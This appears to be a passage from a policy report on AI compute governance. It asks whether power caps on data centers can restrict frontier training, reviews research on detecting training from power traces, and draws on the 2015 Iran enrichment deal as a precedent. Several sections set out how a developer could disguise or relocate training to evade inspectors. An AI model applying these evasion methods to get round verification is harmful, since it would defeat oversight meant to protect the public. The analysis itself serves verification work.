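1. The same chips can do both training and inference.
2. Power capacity measures how much computing a site could do, and is the same whatever the chips are working on.
3. A cap on capacity therefore permits any division between training and inference, including one that changes every week.

A cap on metered power does not separate training from inference, because a megawatt-hour adds the same amount to the reading whichever it is used for.

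The claim about chips has exceptions. Amazon designed separate chips for training and inference, and a fleet built for inference may lack the fast network that a large training run needs. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, note that a model with 176 billion parameters can serve users from a single eight-GPU server, whereas developers train large models on big clusters with fast links between servers. An agreement could use this difference by limiting the links between racks, but inspectors would have to enforce that limit inside the data centers.

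### Moving a declared inference fleet to training

Suppose a company under a 500 MW capacity cap fills a 500 MW site with Vera Rubin racks, which hold about 116,000 GPUs in total. It truthfully declares that it uses 100 MW for training and 400 MW for serving customers. At 4.3 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations per megawatt-month, the 100 MW used for training would take almost 12 months to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

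The company then stops serving customers and uses the whole site for the training run, which now takes about ten weeks. It has bought no chips or transformers and built nothing, so satellite images and sales records contain no sign of the change. The site stays within its power cap throughout. If the racks already have a suitable network, the company mainly has to restart its software.

A cap on metered power would slow the company slightly. Patel and colleagues found that peak power reached 97 percent of the provisioned amount in training clusters and 79 percent in inference clusters. By those figures, the site's peak would rise from about 413 MW to 485 MW. If the cap were 413 MW, the company would have to switch off some chips or slow them down, and the run would take up to two weeks longer.

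Customers would notice if a popular service disappeared, so a company could not easily hide a switch of all its chips from inference to training. It could more easily hide a switch of only some chips, or of chips that had served only its own staff.

SpaceX says in a stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity there and at Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then use that capacity for its own training without changing either site's power capacity.

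### Inference that contributes to training

Even an inspector who could watch every chip would have trouble classifying some of the work as training or inference. A language model first learns from existing text, in a stage called pre-training. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference done as part of training, and it can take up much of this stage's computation.

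An agreement would have to specify whether generating these answers counts as training. If it doesn't, a company could generate the answers at a site declared for inference and send them to another site that updates the model. The first site's declaration would be accurate, even though its work was part of a training run.

Companies also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models, and those models can belong to other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chips were doing inference for what looked like customers, and a competitor could train on the results.

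Automated research makes training and inference even harder to separate. AI agents write code and run experiments through inference, and their discoveries can make the next model better or cheaper to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve their successors. A company with that plan could progress rapidly during a ban on large training runs if it could still run as many agents as it liked.

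### How AI companies divide their computing

Companies rarely disclose how much computing goes to each activity, but available estimates suggest that the largest training runs take a small share. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimated the operations that went into each company's released models and converted them to dollars using assumed rental prices and utilization. They then compared the result with the company's total spending on computing for research and development.

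| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that family of models, the median estimate would be about 12 percent. Still, final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, even though they differ greatly in size and business.

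These figures leave out the computing that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. If final runs took the same share of R&D computing at Anthropic as at the other three companies, they accounted for 6 to 14 percent of its computing spending. Patel and colleagues cited earlier estimates that inference could make up more than 90 percent of all computing for language models, so the split has probably changed or varies widely between companies.

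A company that normally spends 6 to 14 percent of its computing budget on final training runs could make a single run 7 to 17 times as large as all of them together, if it stopped everything else and its chips and networks were suitable. A cap based on how companies divide their computing today would permit this.

### Whether power traces reveal the workload

Supporters of a cap can reply that the meter that enforces it might also show what the chips are doing, if it takes readings quickly enough. Large training runs have a distinctive power pattern, because in every step the chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results. Choukse, Warrier and other engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle during the exchange.

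In recordings from a large training job on H100 racks, Choukse and colleagues found that power varied mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They warn that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100s falling from full power to idle together would produce a 67 MW swing. Real swings are often smaller. When Patel and colleagues trained three language models, GPU power between steps fell to 75 percent of its rated value for one model, 50 percent for another and 20 percent for the third.

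*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that these power swings pass through the site's distribution equipment and substation to the grid connection, so an inspector could record them without entering a building.

Inference is much steadier across a whole site. A server's power jumps while it processes a user's prompt and then falls while it writes the answer, but requests reach different servers at different times, so the jumps tend to cancel out. Patel and colleagues compared production clusters at a large cloud provider:

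| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, as a share of provisioned power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest jump within two seconds | 37.5% of provisioned power | 9% of provisioned power |
| Usual pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

Power use for inference follows a daily cycle because people use the service more at some hours than others. Even a billing meter that averages over 15 minutes would record this cycle, although it would miss the swings between training steps. If a declared inference fleet lost its daily cycle, inspectors would have a reason to ask why. But the explanation might be innocent, since agents that work all night and customers in many time zones also flatten the cycle.

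Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether software could recognize training from a faster meter on a site's incoming supply. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated training with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* and built their own model of inference. Their method has three steps:

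1. The software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame.
2. It looks for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only slowly from one frame to the next.
3. It reports training if that oscillation is stronger than a threshold, which the researchers set so that only 1 percent of the simulated inference records exceeded it.

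The software has to follow a changing frequency because real training speeds up and slows down, for instance when chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the frequency was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The tracking method detected at least 96 percent at every level of drift tested. This method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

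A 1 percent false-alarm rate would be too high for continuous monitoring, because each day a compliant site produces 288 five-minute records and would set off about three false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's evidence, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

The simulated owner also had eight ways to disguise training. Most barely reduced detection. The most effective one, which makes the schedule irregular, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute records, but the software still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way within a day. Longer monitoring would probably not have caught most of the remaining 13 percent.

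In a small real experiment, the most effective way of disguising training also required 93 percent more computation to reach the same model quality. At that rate, the ten-week run on the 500 MW site would take about four and a half months. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

### Measurements closer to the chip

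Other researchers have classified real workloads using sensors at or inside the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted these into training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference.

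Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. After they trained the software on examples of disguised training, it detected three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when the examples did not include the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and an extra rule for recognizing parameter updates raised that to at least 98 percent. However, these results come from a single chip, and inspectors would need physical access to every chip they monitored this way.

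Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in sensors for power, temperature and activity, so they needed no extra hardware. Their data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to AI. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's accuracy averaged 98.2 percent across disguises but was only 42.6 percent on the hardest one. They also point out that the owner's software reads these sensors, so a dishonest owner could send false readings or replay old ones.

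In 2025 Baker and colleagues considered power draw too coarse to complete any part of verification by itself. The newer results suggest it can do more than they thought, especially over long periods. But the easiest method to use, a single meter outside the building, is the one nobody has tested on a real data center.

### Why the signal may fade

Data centers have strong reasons to smooth their power draw besides hiding training. Turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they oscillate easily, and a large load that varies at the same rate can damage equipment or destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some data-center projects have been rejected because of this risk. Utilities can therefore require a smooth load as a condition of connecting a site.

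Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to steady a data center's power draw during training. Software can give the GPUs extra work whenever their power is about to fall. The chips can enforce a minimum power level, as NVIDIA's GB200 can. Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge while the GPUs pause and discharge while they calculate. When they simulated a minimum of 90 percent of rated power on a recording of H100 power use, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Storage avoids that waste but costs more to install.

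Some of these methods are already in use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company deployed on real training jobs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that makes the power drawn from the grid change gradually, over tens of seconds, when the rack's power suddenly falls by 80 percent.

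Inspectors could work around batteries by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is harder when the storage is inside the racks. If the chips do extra work to keep their own power steady, the slow swings don't appear on any cable outside the chip. A much faster probe might still distinguish the extra work from training, but the studies so far haven't shown that it can. The GB200's built-in feature leaves some variation, because it allows swings of at least 20 percent of the chip's rated power.

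In the simulations, the software still detected training that ran alongside other jobs, even when training made up only 20 percent of the AI load. The greater risk is misreading the rhythm, because inference that processes large batches of documents can produce one like that of training, as can some computing unrelated to AI. If an agreement allows small training runs, inspectors will expect to find training rhythms and will have to work out how large each run is, which they can't tell from the frequency of the swings. In reinforcement learning, many chips are only writing answers, so their power use may look like that of inference.

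A developer can also spread one training run across several sites, each under its own power cap. Five sites capped at 100 MW each could share a 500 MW training run. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if the sites work in lockstep, their power draw follows the same rhythm. Inspectors might therefore connect two apparently separate sites by comparing their readings. However, they would need precisely timed readings from all of the sites, some of which might be in countries outside the agreement.

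Sites that exchange results less often would not need to keep the same rhythm. Distant sites have a practical reason to exchange results less often, because the links between them are slow. Choukse and colleagues also ask developers to explore less synchronized training to protect the grid, although they note that such methods have so far tended to produce less accurate models. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training without a common rhythm. If developers make less synchronized training work well, power readings will become less useful for detecting training, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

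### Whether a cap should restrain inference

People worried mainly about large training runs have good reason to consider a power cap too broad. To make a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP take any company at least a year, even if the company stopped all its other work, negotiators would have to limit each company to about 97 MW across all its sites. That is less than a tenth of what the New Carlisle campus alone can use. The same limit would also cover the power each company uses to serve customers, run experiments and do safety research. A rule against the training run itself, if inspectors could enforce it, would not restrict that other work.

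A cap on every AI data center, meant to limit a few training runs, would also restrict many businesses and researchers that aren't building the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

A power cap limits both training and inference, which is an advantage for people worried about the total amount of AI activity. A model that can carry out cyberattacks or replace researchers becomes more powerful when its owner can run a million copies instead of a thousand, even if nobody trains a better one. A power cap limits the number of copies without requiring inspectors to decide whether an agent's work counts as training. The limit would loosen as chips and software improved. If recent trends continue, the number of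 agents that could run under the cap would grow faster than the amount of raw computation.

A broad cap also becomes easier to justify as companies rely more on inference to develop new models. If building a model consists mostly of generating answers, writing synthetic data and running research agents, a rule that exempts inference would leave most of that work unrestricted. A government that wanted only to prevent a few very large pre-training runs would still do better to limit those runs directly and use power readings to decide which sites to inspect.

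## Limits on uranium enrichment as a precedent

Governments have already tried to limit a technology that uses the same machines for permitted and forbidden purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and in 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to restrict its enrichment capacity. Decades earlier, American intelligence analysts used electricity supplies to estimate how much bomb material the Soviet Union could make.

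### Separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.711 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually to 3 to 5 percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

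Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation begins with a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of U-235. V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material approaches either pure isotope, so splitting a batch into a richer part and a poorer part raises the total value. Separative work, S, is the size of that increase:

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

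P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. Enrichment consumes no uranium, so F = P + W. The amount of U-235 also stays the same, so F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W, where each x is the fraction of U-235 by mass.

According to an explanation from MIT, separative work (S) is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal cascade, and therefore to the energy and equipment that enrichment requires. *The Devil's Work*, an article from the American Physical Society, calls separative work units (SWUs) a measure of energy, which is misleading because the electricity needed for one SWU depends on the type of machine.

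### One bomb's worth from 5,060 centrifuges

The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. Estimates of breakout time usually assume that a bomb needs what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives this quantity as 25 kg.

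Suppose the plant turns natural uranium into 25 kg of 90 percent uranium and leaves waste containing 0.3 percent U-235. The feed it needs is:

F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

The waste is then 5,431 kg. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so:

S = (25 × 1.758) + (5,431 × 5.771) − (5,456 × 4.869) ≈ 4,820 SWU

The Washington Institute, a think tank, gives a similar figure of about 5,000 SWU. If the 25 kg refers to the U-235 alone, the bomb needs 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce.

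Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each, according to the Washington Institute. At those rates, 5,060 of them would need about 11 to 15 months to do 4,820 SWU.

A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens this a great deal. The table uses 1 SWU per machine per year. In the lower three rows, the waste has the same enrichment as the starting material in the row above.

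| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 5,456 kg | 4,820 SWU | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 754 kg | 1,310 SWU | 3 months |
| 20% | 132 kg | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, when the plant has to process tonnes of uranium instead of tens of kilograms. A country with enough reactor-grade uranium, enriched to 3.67 percent, has already done almost three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

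Real plants are slower than the formula suggests. With 9,000 machines and a stock of 3.5 percent uranium, the formula gives less than two months, but the Washington Institute estimated three. Operators would probably have to either spend time reconnecting the cascades or pass the same uranium through them several times, a method called batch recycling. Glaser (2008) simulated batch recycling for a typical first-generation machine in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*.

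### What the deal limited

EEAS's *Annex I*, the part of the agreement that covers Iran's nuclear program, contains these limits on enrichment:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all IR-1s, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67% | 15 years |
| Research using uranium | Four advanced models only | 10 years |
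| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment, no nuclear material and at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years |
| Other enrichment sites | None outside Natanz | 15 years |

The limits had to work together. A cap on centrifuges alone would have let Iran build up a large stock of 3.67 percent uranium and enrich it to weapons grade in about three months. The permitted 300 kg of UF6 contains 203 kg of uranium, about a quarter of the 3.67 percent uranium needed to make one bomb. Starting with that stock and continuing with natural uranium, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would take about nine months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb if each performed 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, or 12 months at 0.75 SWU.

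A cap on the number of centrifuges also required a limit on their quality. Iran could test advanced centrifuges only in small numbers. For two models, technicians had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted gas recombined and nobody could collect the enriched gas. Surplus centrifuges went into a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could take one out only to replace a failed centrifuge of the same type, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. The parties also agreed to remove the rotors from one cascade in the pilot plant and inject epoxy resin into its pipes.

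Inspectors could visit Natanz daily. They could also follow uranium from the ore stage for 25 years and keep an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge parts, for 20 years. Iran would therefore have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge workshop to supply a secret plant.

If the IAEA requested access to a suspected undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to settle the matter with the inspectors. If they could not agree, a commission of the parties had seven days to recommend a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to comply. The whole procedure could take 24 days.

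### Why negotiators wanted a year

Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in two or three months. US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz wrote in an article quoted by JTA that the deal would extend this time to at least a year, for at least ten years. A year would give other governments time to notice a violation and respond. The one-year figure was a political judgment and does not correspond to any physical threshold in enrichment.

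Critics disputed whether the deal achieved it. Kuperman called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would use only the permitted 5,060 centrifuges and leave about 14,000 others in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agrees that Iran would use the stored machines, but argues that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of them takes considerable time. A critic in an exchange published by Harvard's Belfer Center estimated a breakout time of about three months, assuming that Iran reinstalled its better machines first and converted some leftover 20 percent uranium back to gas.

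Analysts also disagreed about what would happen once the ten-year limits expired. The Arms Control Association (*Appendix D*) expected limits on advanced centrifuges to keep Iran's total enrichment capacity constant from year 11 to year 13. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential research plan, estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13.

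Breakout time is also an incomplete measure of danger. *Appendix D* reports that US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb through secret plants than by openly using declared ones. The Arms Control Association also points out that breakout time measures a country's capability without accounting for its intentions.

### Compliance, withdrawal and expansion

The IAEA checked Iran's compliance from January 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, but Iran kept to the limits for another year. In January 2019, the US director of national intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about 12 months.

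Iran began openly exceeding the limits in May 2019, and usually told the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The Arms Control Association interpreted these steps as pressure on the other parties to lift sanctions, since Iran said it would return to compliance if they did.

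The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment in June 2022. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants but could no longer track centrifuge production, and the IAEA says it will never be able to reconstruct the record of that production. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that in November 2024 Iran announced a quadrupling of its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent, in retaliation for an IAEA resolution against it.

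By June 2025, Iran's three declared plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the uranium in the 300 kg of UF6 that the deal allowed. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

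Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The strikes also ended inspections at the plants.

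In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, June 2026) concludes that the agency can't give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency has seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but the images can't show what the vehicles carried.

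An interim US-Iran deal hasn't restored inspectors' access to Iran's enrichment sites. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general said inspectors would visit the sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (AP, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

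On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, 17 months later, the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels.

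### How a photograph revealed a plant's power supply

In the 1950s, an enrichment plant was much harder to conceal. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force UF6 gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. The gas has to go through thousands of barriers, with a compressor at each stage, so the plants used enormous amounts of electricity.

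*Cold War Atomic Intel* describes how the Soviet Union also hid nuclear sites in closed cities, which were in dense forest and didn't appear on maps. Aerial photography was difficult too. *Mission to Birch Woods*, a CIA account, describes a proposal to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The State Department refused permission in December 1949.

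In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt tells how the CIA's Charles Reeves worked out the power supply of a diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals. In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet magazine. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

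Reeves had once run a similar control room in Boston. He recognized one station on the diagram, a hydroelectric dam with 24 small generators, because a Soviet trade journal had published the layout of its power lines. He then identified its neighbors by matching the number of generators at each station with other reports. For the rest, he used more than a hundred articles from Soviet newspapers and journals, accounts of returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

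One clue came from a book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals, which gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from the line's starting point and found that this distance ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959, he estimated that the plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. That was about half the power used at Oak Ridge, the main American site. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk three months later, and analysts concluded from the images that his figure was about 10 percent too high. A later CIA study put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant would have needed roughly 15 percent of it.

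The estimate was useful because a diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses. Analysts who knew a plant's power and efficiency could work out how much uranium it might enrich, much as inspectors would convert megawatts into FLOP under a power cap. But Reeves took eight months to estimate the power of a few sites that the CIA already knew or suspected were nuclear.

### From diffusion to centrifuges

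Diffusion takes roughly 2,500 kWh per SWU, and modern centrifuges take about 50. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Separative Work Unit Requirements for Uranium Enrichment from 0.711% to 3.5% U-235*, gives a range of up to 60 kWh for centrifuges. Switching from diffusion to centrifuges therefore cut the electricity needed for the same enrichment by a factor of 40 to 50.

At 2,500 kWh per SWU, a 1,000 MW diffusion plant produces about 3.5 million SWU a year. A modern centrifuge plant could do the same work with 20 MW, as much as many factories use. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 12,000 MWh by diffusion, or a steady 1.4 MW for a year. With modern centrifuges it takes about 240 MWh, or 28 kW for a year, roughly the power of sixteen H100 chips with their cooling. Iran's older IR-1 centrifuges probably use more, but even at ten times that rate a small plant would not stand out on a national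 grid.

The Soviet Union later switched to centrifuges too, which made the old method of estimating its output unreliable. Suppose the operator of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant shut down 50 MW of diffusion equipment and used that power for centrifuges. Total power use would stay the same, but output would more than triple. An analyst who didn't know about the change would still estimate 3.5 million SWU a year, when the true figure would be about 12 million.

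The 2015 Iran deal restricted enrichment by limiting the centrifuges, the places where Iran could operate them and the uranium that came out. Negotiators had these better measures available, and the deal set no limit on electricity. Its closest step to controlling power was to place surplus frequency inverters, which regulate the speed of centrifuge motors, in monitored storage.

### Efficiency and size

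AI data centers today resemble diffusion plants more than centrifuge plants. The largest use about as much power as Verkh Neyvinsk did, and their substations and cooling equipment are visible from space. A power cap would work about as well on them as it would have on the enrichment plants of 1959. Supporters of a cap therefore have to know how long AI will need that much power.

If AI hardware kept becoming 34 percent more energy-efficient each year, a fixed amount of computation would need one-fiftieth of the power after about 13 years. If algorithms improved too, a fixed level of capability would need one-fiftieth of the power much sooner. It would take about seven years if algorithms became 30 percent more efficient each year, and less than three if they became three times as efficient each year.

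Unlike enrichment, AI has continued to use more power as it has become more efficient, because companies want ever more capable models. A country needs only a limited amount of bomb material, so its enrichment plant could stay small once centrifuges were available. A government would probably still need large sites to develop the world's most advanced AI, but it might not need them to reach a fixed dangerous capability.

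Chip efficiency is also easier to track than centrifuge efficiency was, because inspectors could test chips that are on sale, whereas the Soviet Union kept its centrifuges secret. Better algorithms are harder to track, because companies can keep them secret.

The Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges held Iran's enrichment capacity steady only because they all had to be IR-1s, so Iran could not replace them with more efficient models. An equivalent rule for AI would let data centers use only chips of a certain generation and would restrict testing of newer ones. That would be far harder to negotiate, because chip design is a huge commercial industry, while Iran's centrifuge program was a state project with few outside customers.

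### Permitted work and stockpiles

Permitted and forbidden enrichment use the same centrifuges but make clearly different physical products. Uranium at 3.67 percent is reactor fuel, and uranium at 90 percent is bomb material. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal let the IAEA install instruments that measured the enrichment level continuously, so inspectors could tell what the centrifuges were making without knowing much about how they worked.

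AI has no equivalent measurement. Power readings may distinguish training from inference, with some errors, but they can't show whether a model is dangerous. An inspector might measure a model's abilities by testing it, but the developer would have to provide the right model.

Stockpiles are a problem in both fields, and AI has two kinds. Unused chips resemble Iran's stored centrifuges, and inspectors could count and seal them in much the same way. A partly trained model is more like enriched uranium, because some of the work is already done. If an agreement allowed training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could save the finished model and later continue training it to a total of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. About a fifth of the computation would already be complete, so finishing in a given time would take about a fifth less power.

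Inspectors could weigh Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran could stay below the 300 kg limit by selling the surplus abroad or diluting it, and inspectors could confirm that it was gone. Deleting an AI model is weak evidence that the model is gone, because the developer may have kept a copy on a few disks. A power cap would neither find nor remove that copy, just as bombing Iran's enrichment plants did not establish where its 60 percent enriched uranium was.

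### Inspectors' access

A power cap has one clear advantage over the Iran deal in that its inspectors would be looking for something large. The Isfahan plant shows how little outsiders may learn about an enrichment site in a tunnel, even in a country that several intelligence services watch closely. A 200 MW data center in the same tunnel would need a substation, heavy power lines and a way to release its heat.

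Monitoring would probably be affordable too. The IAEA estimated that it would cost €10.4 million a year to check Iran's 2015 commitments and apply the broader access rules Iran had accepted. Inspecting hundreds of data centers would cost more, but still very little compared with building them.

The 24-day procedure for suspect sites would be less suitable for AI. Enriching uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean up, so some evidence survives a delay of a few weeks. A data center's owner could use the time to remove the chips and claim that the building had never opened. The power equipment would still be there, so inspectors could tell how much computing the site could have supported, but perhaps not what it had done. In 24 days, a site with 1,000 MW of 2026 chips could also complete about two thirds of a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

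### The danger threshold

Uranium enrichment suits an agreement mainly because people know roughly how much material a bomb needs. The 25 kg yardstick is imprecise, and experienced nuclear powers have used less, but it changes slowly and gave negotiators a fixed target for calculating the number of centrifuges. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous AI, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. Partly for this reason, the forum post *AI breakout time* proposes a breakout time of two to three years instead of one.

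A country that has enough highly enriched uranium still has to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that former US officials thought this could take Iran about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment implied roughly 18 months. That delay gives other governments a second chance to respond. A developer that finishes training a forbidden model can start using it almost immediately, so a year of AI breakout time would provide less protection than a year of breakout time did under the Iran deal.

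### Who accepts the limits

The politics also differ. The 2015 deal limited only Iran's program, and the states on the other side were much stronger and could offer sanctions relief. Several of them had nuclear weapons and didn't have to give any up. A power cap on advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China, the countries best able to resist outside pressure.

Although the limits applied to a weaker party, Iran began to exceed them less than three and a half years into the deal. Inspections worked while the deal was in force, and the breakdown began when the United States openly withdrew. A power cap could also fail because a country openly withdrew, even if every site had accurate meters. The loss of the centrifuge records suggests that such a deal could be hard to revive later. If inspectors lost access to data centers for a few years, they could remeasure the power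 capacity of the known sites when they returned, but might never learn how many chips had gone elsewhere in the meantime.

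## What national and local freezes on data centers have shown

In a data-center freeze, a government stops approving new sites or refuses to connect them to the grid. This is a closer parallel to a power cap than the Iran deal, which limited one country's state-run program. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands have tried freezes, and New York and Texas followed in 2026.

A freeze lets existing sites keep running, so it works like a power cap only if total capacity stops growing. These cases can show whether that happens, how long it takes, and whether developers move across a border or find a gap in the freeze's definition of a data center.

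National and local freezes on data centers are weak evidence about cause and effect. There have been only a few, and governments imposed them where growth was already unusually fast, so places without a freeze aren't a fair comparison. Most of these governments wanted to protect the grid, household bills, land or water. They had little reason to stop owners from replacing old servers with faster ones, whereas a government trying to limit AI would have a strong reason to do so.

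### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. The country has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. By 2020, data centers were using about 7 percent of that electricity. The government controls most industrial land, so it could impose the pause by refusing to release any for data centers.

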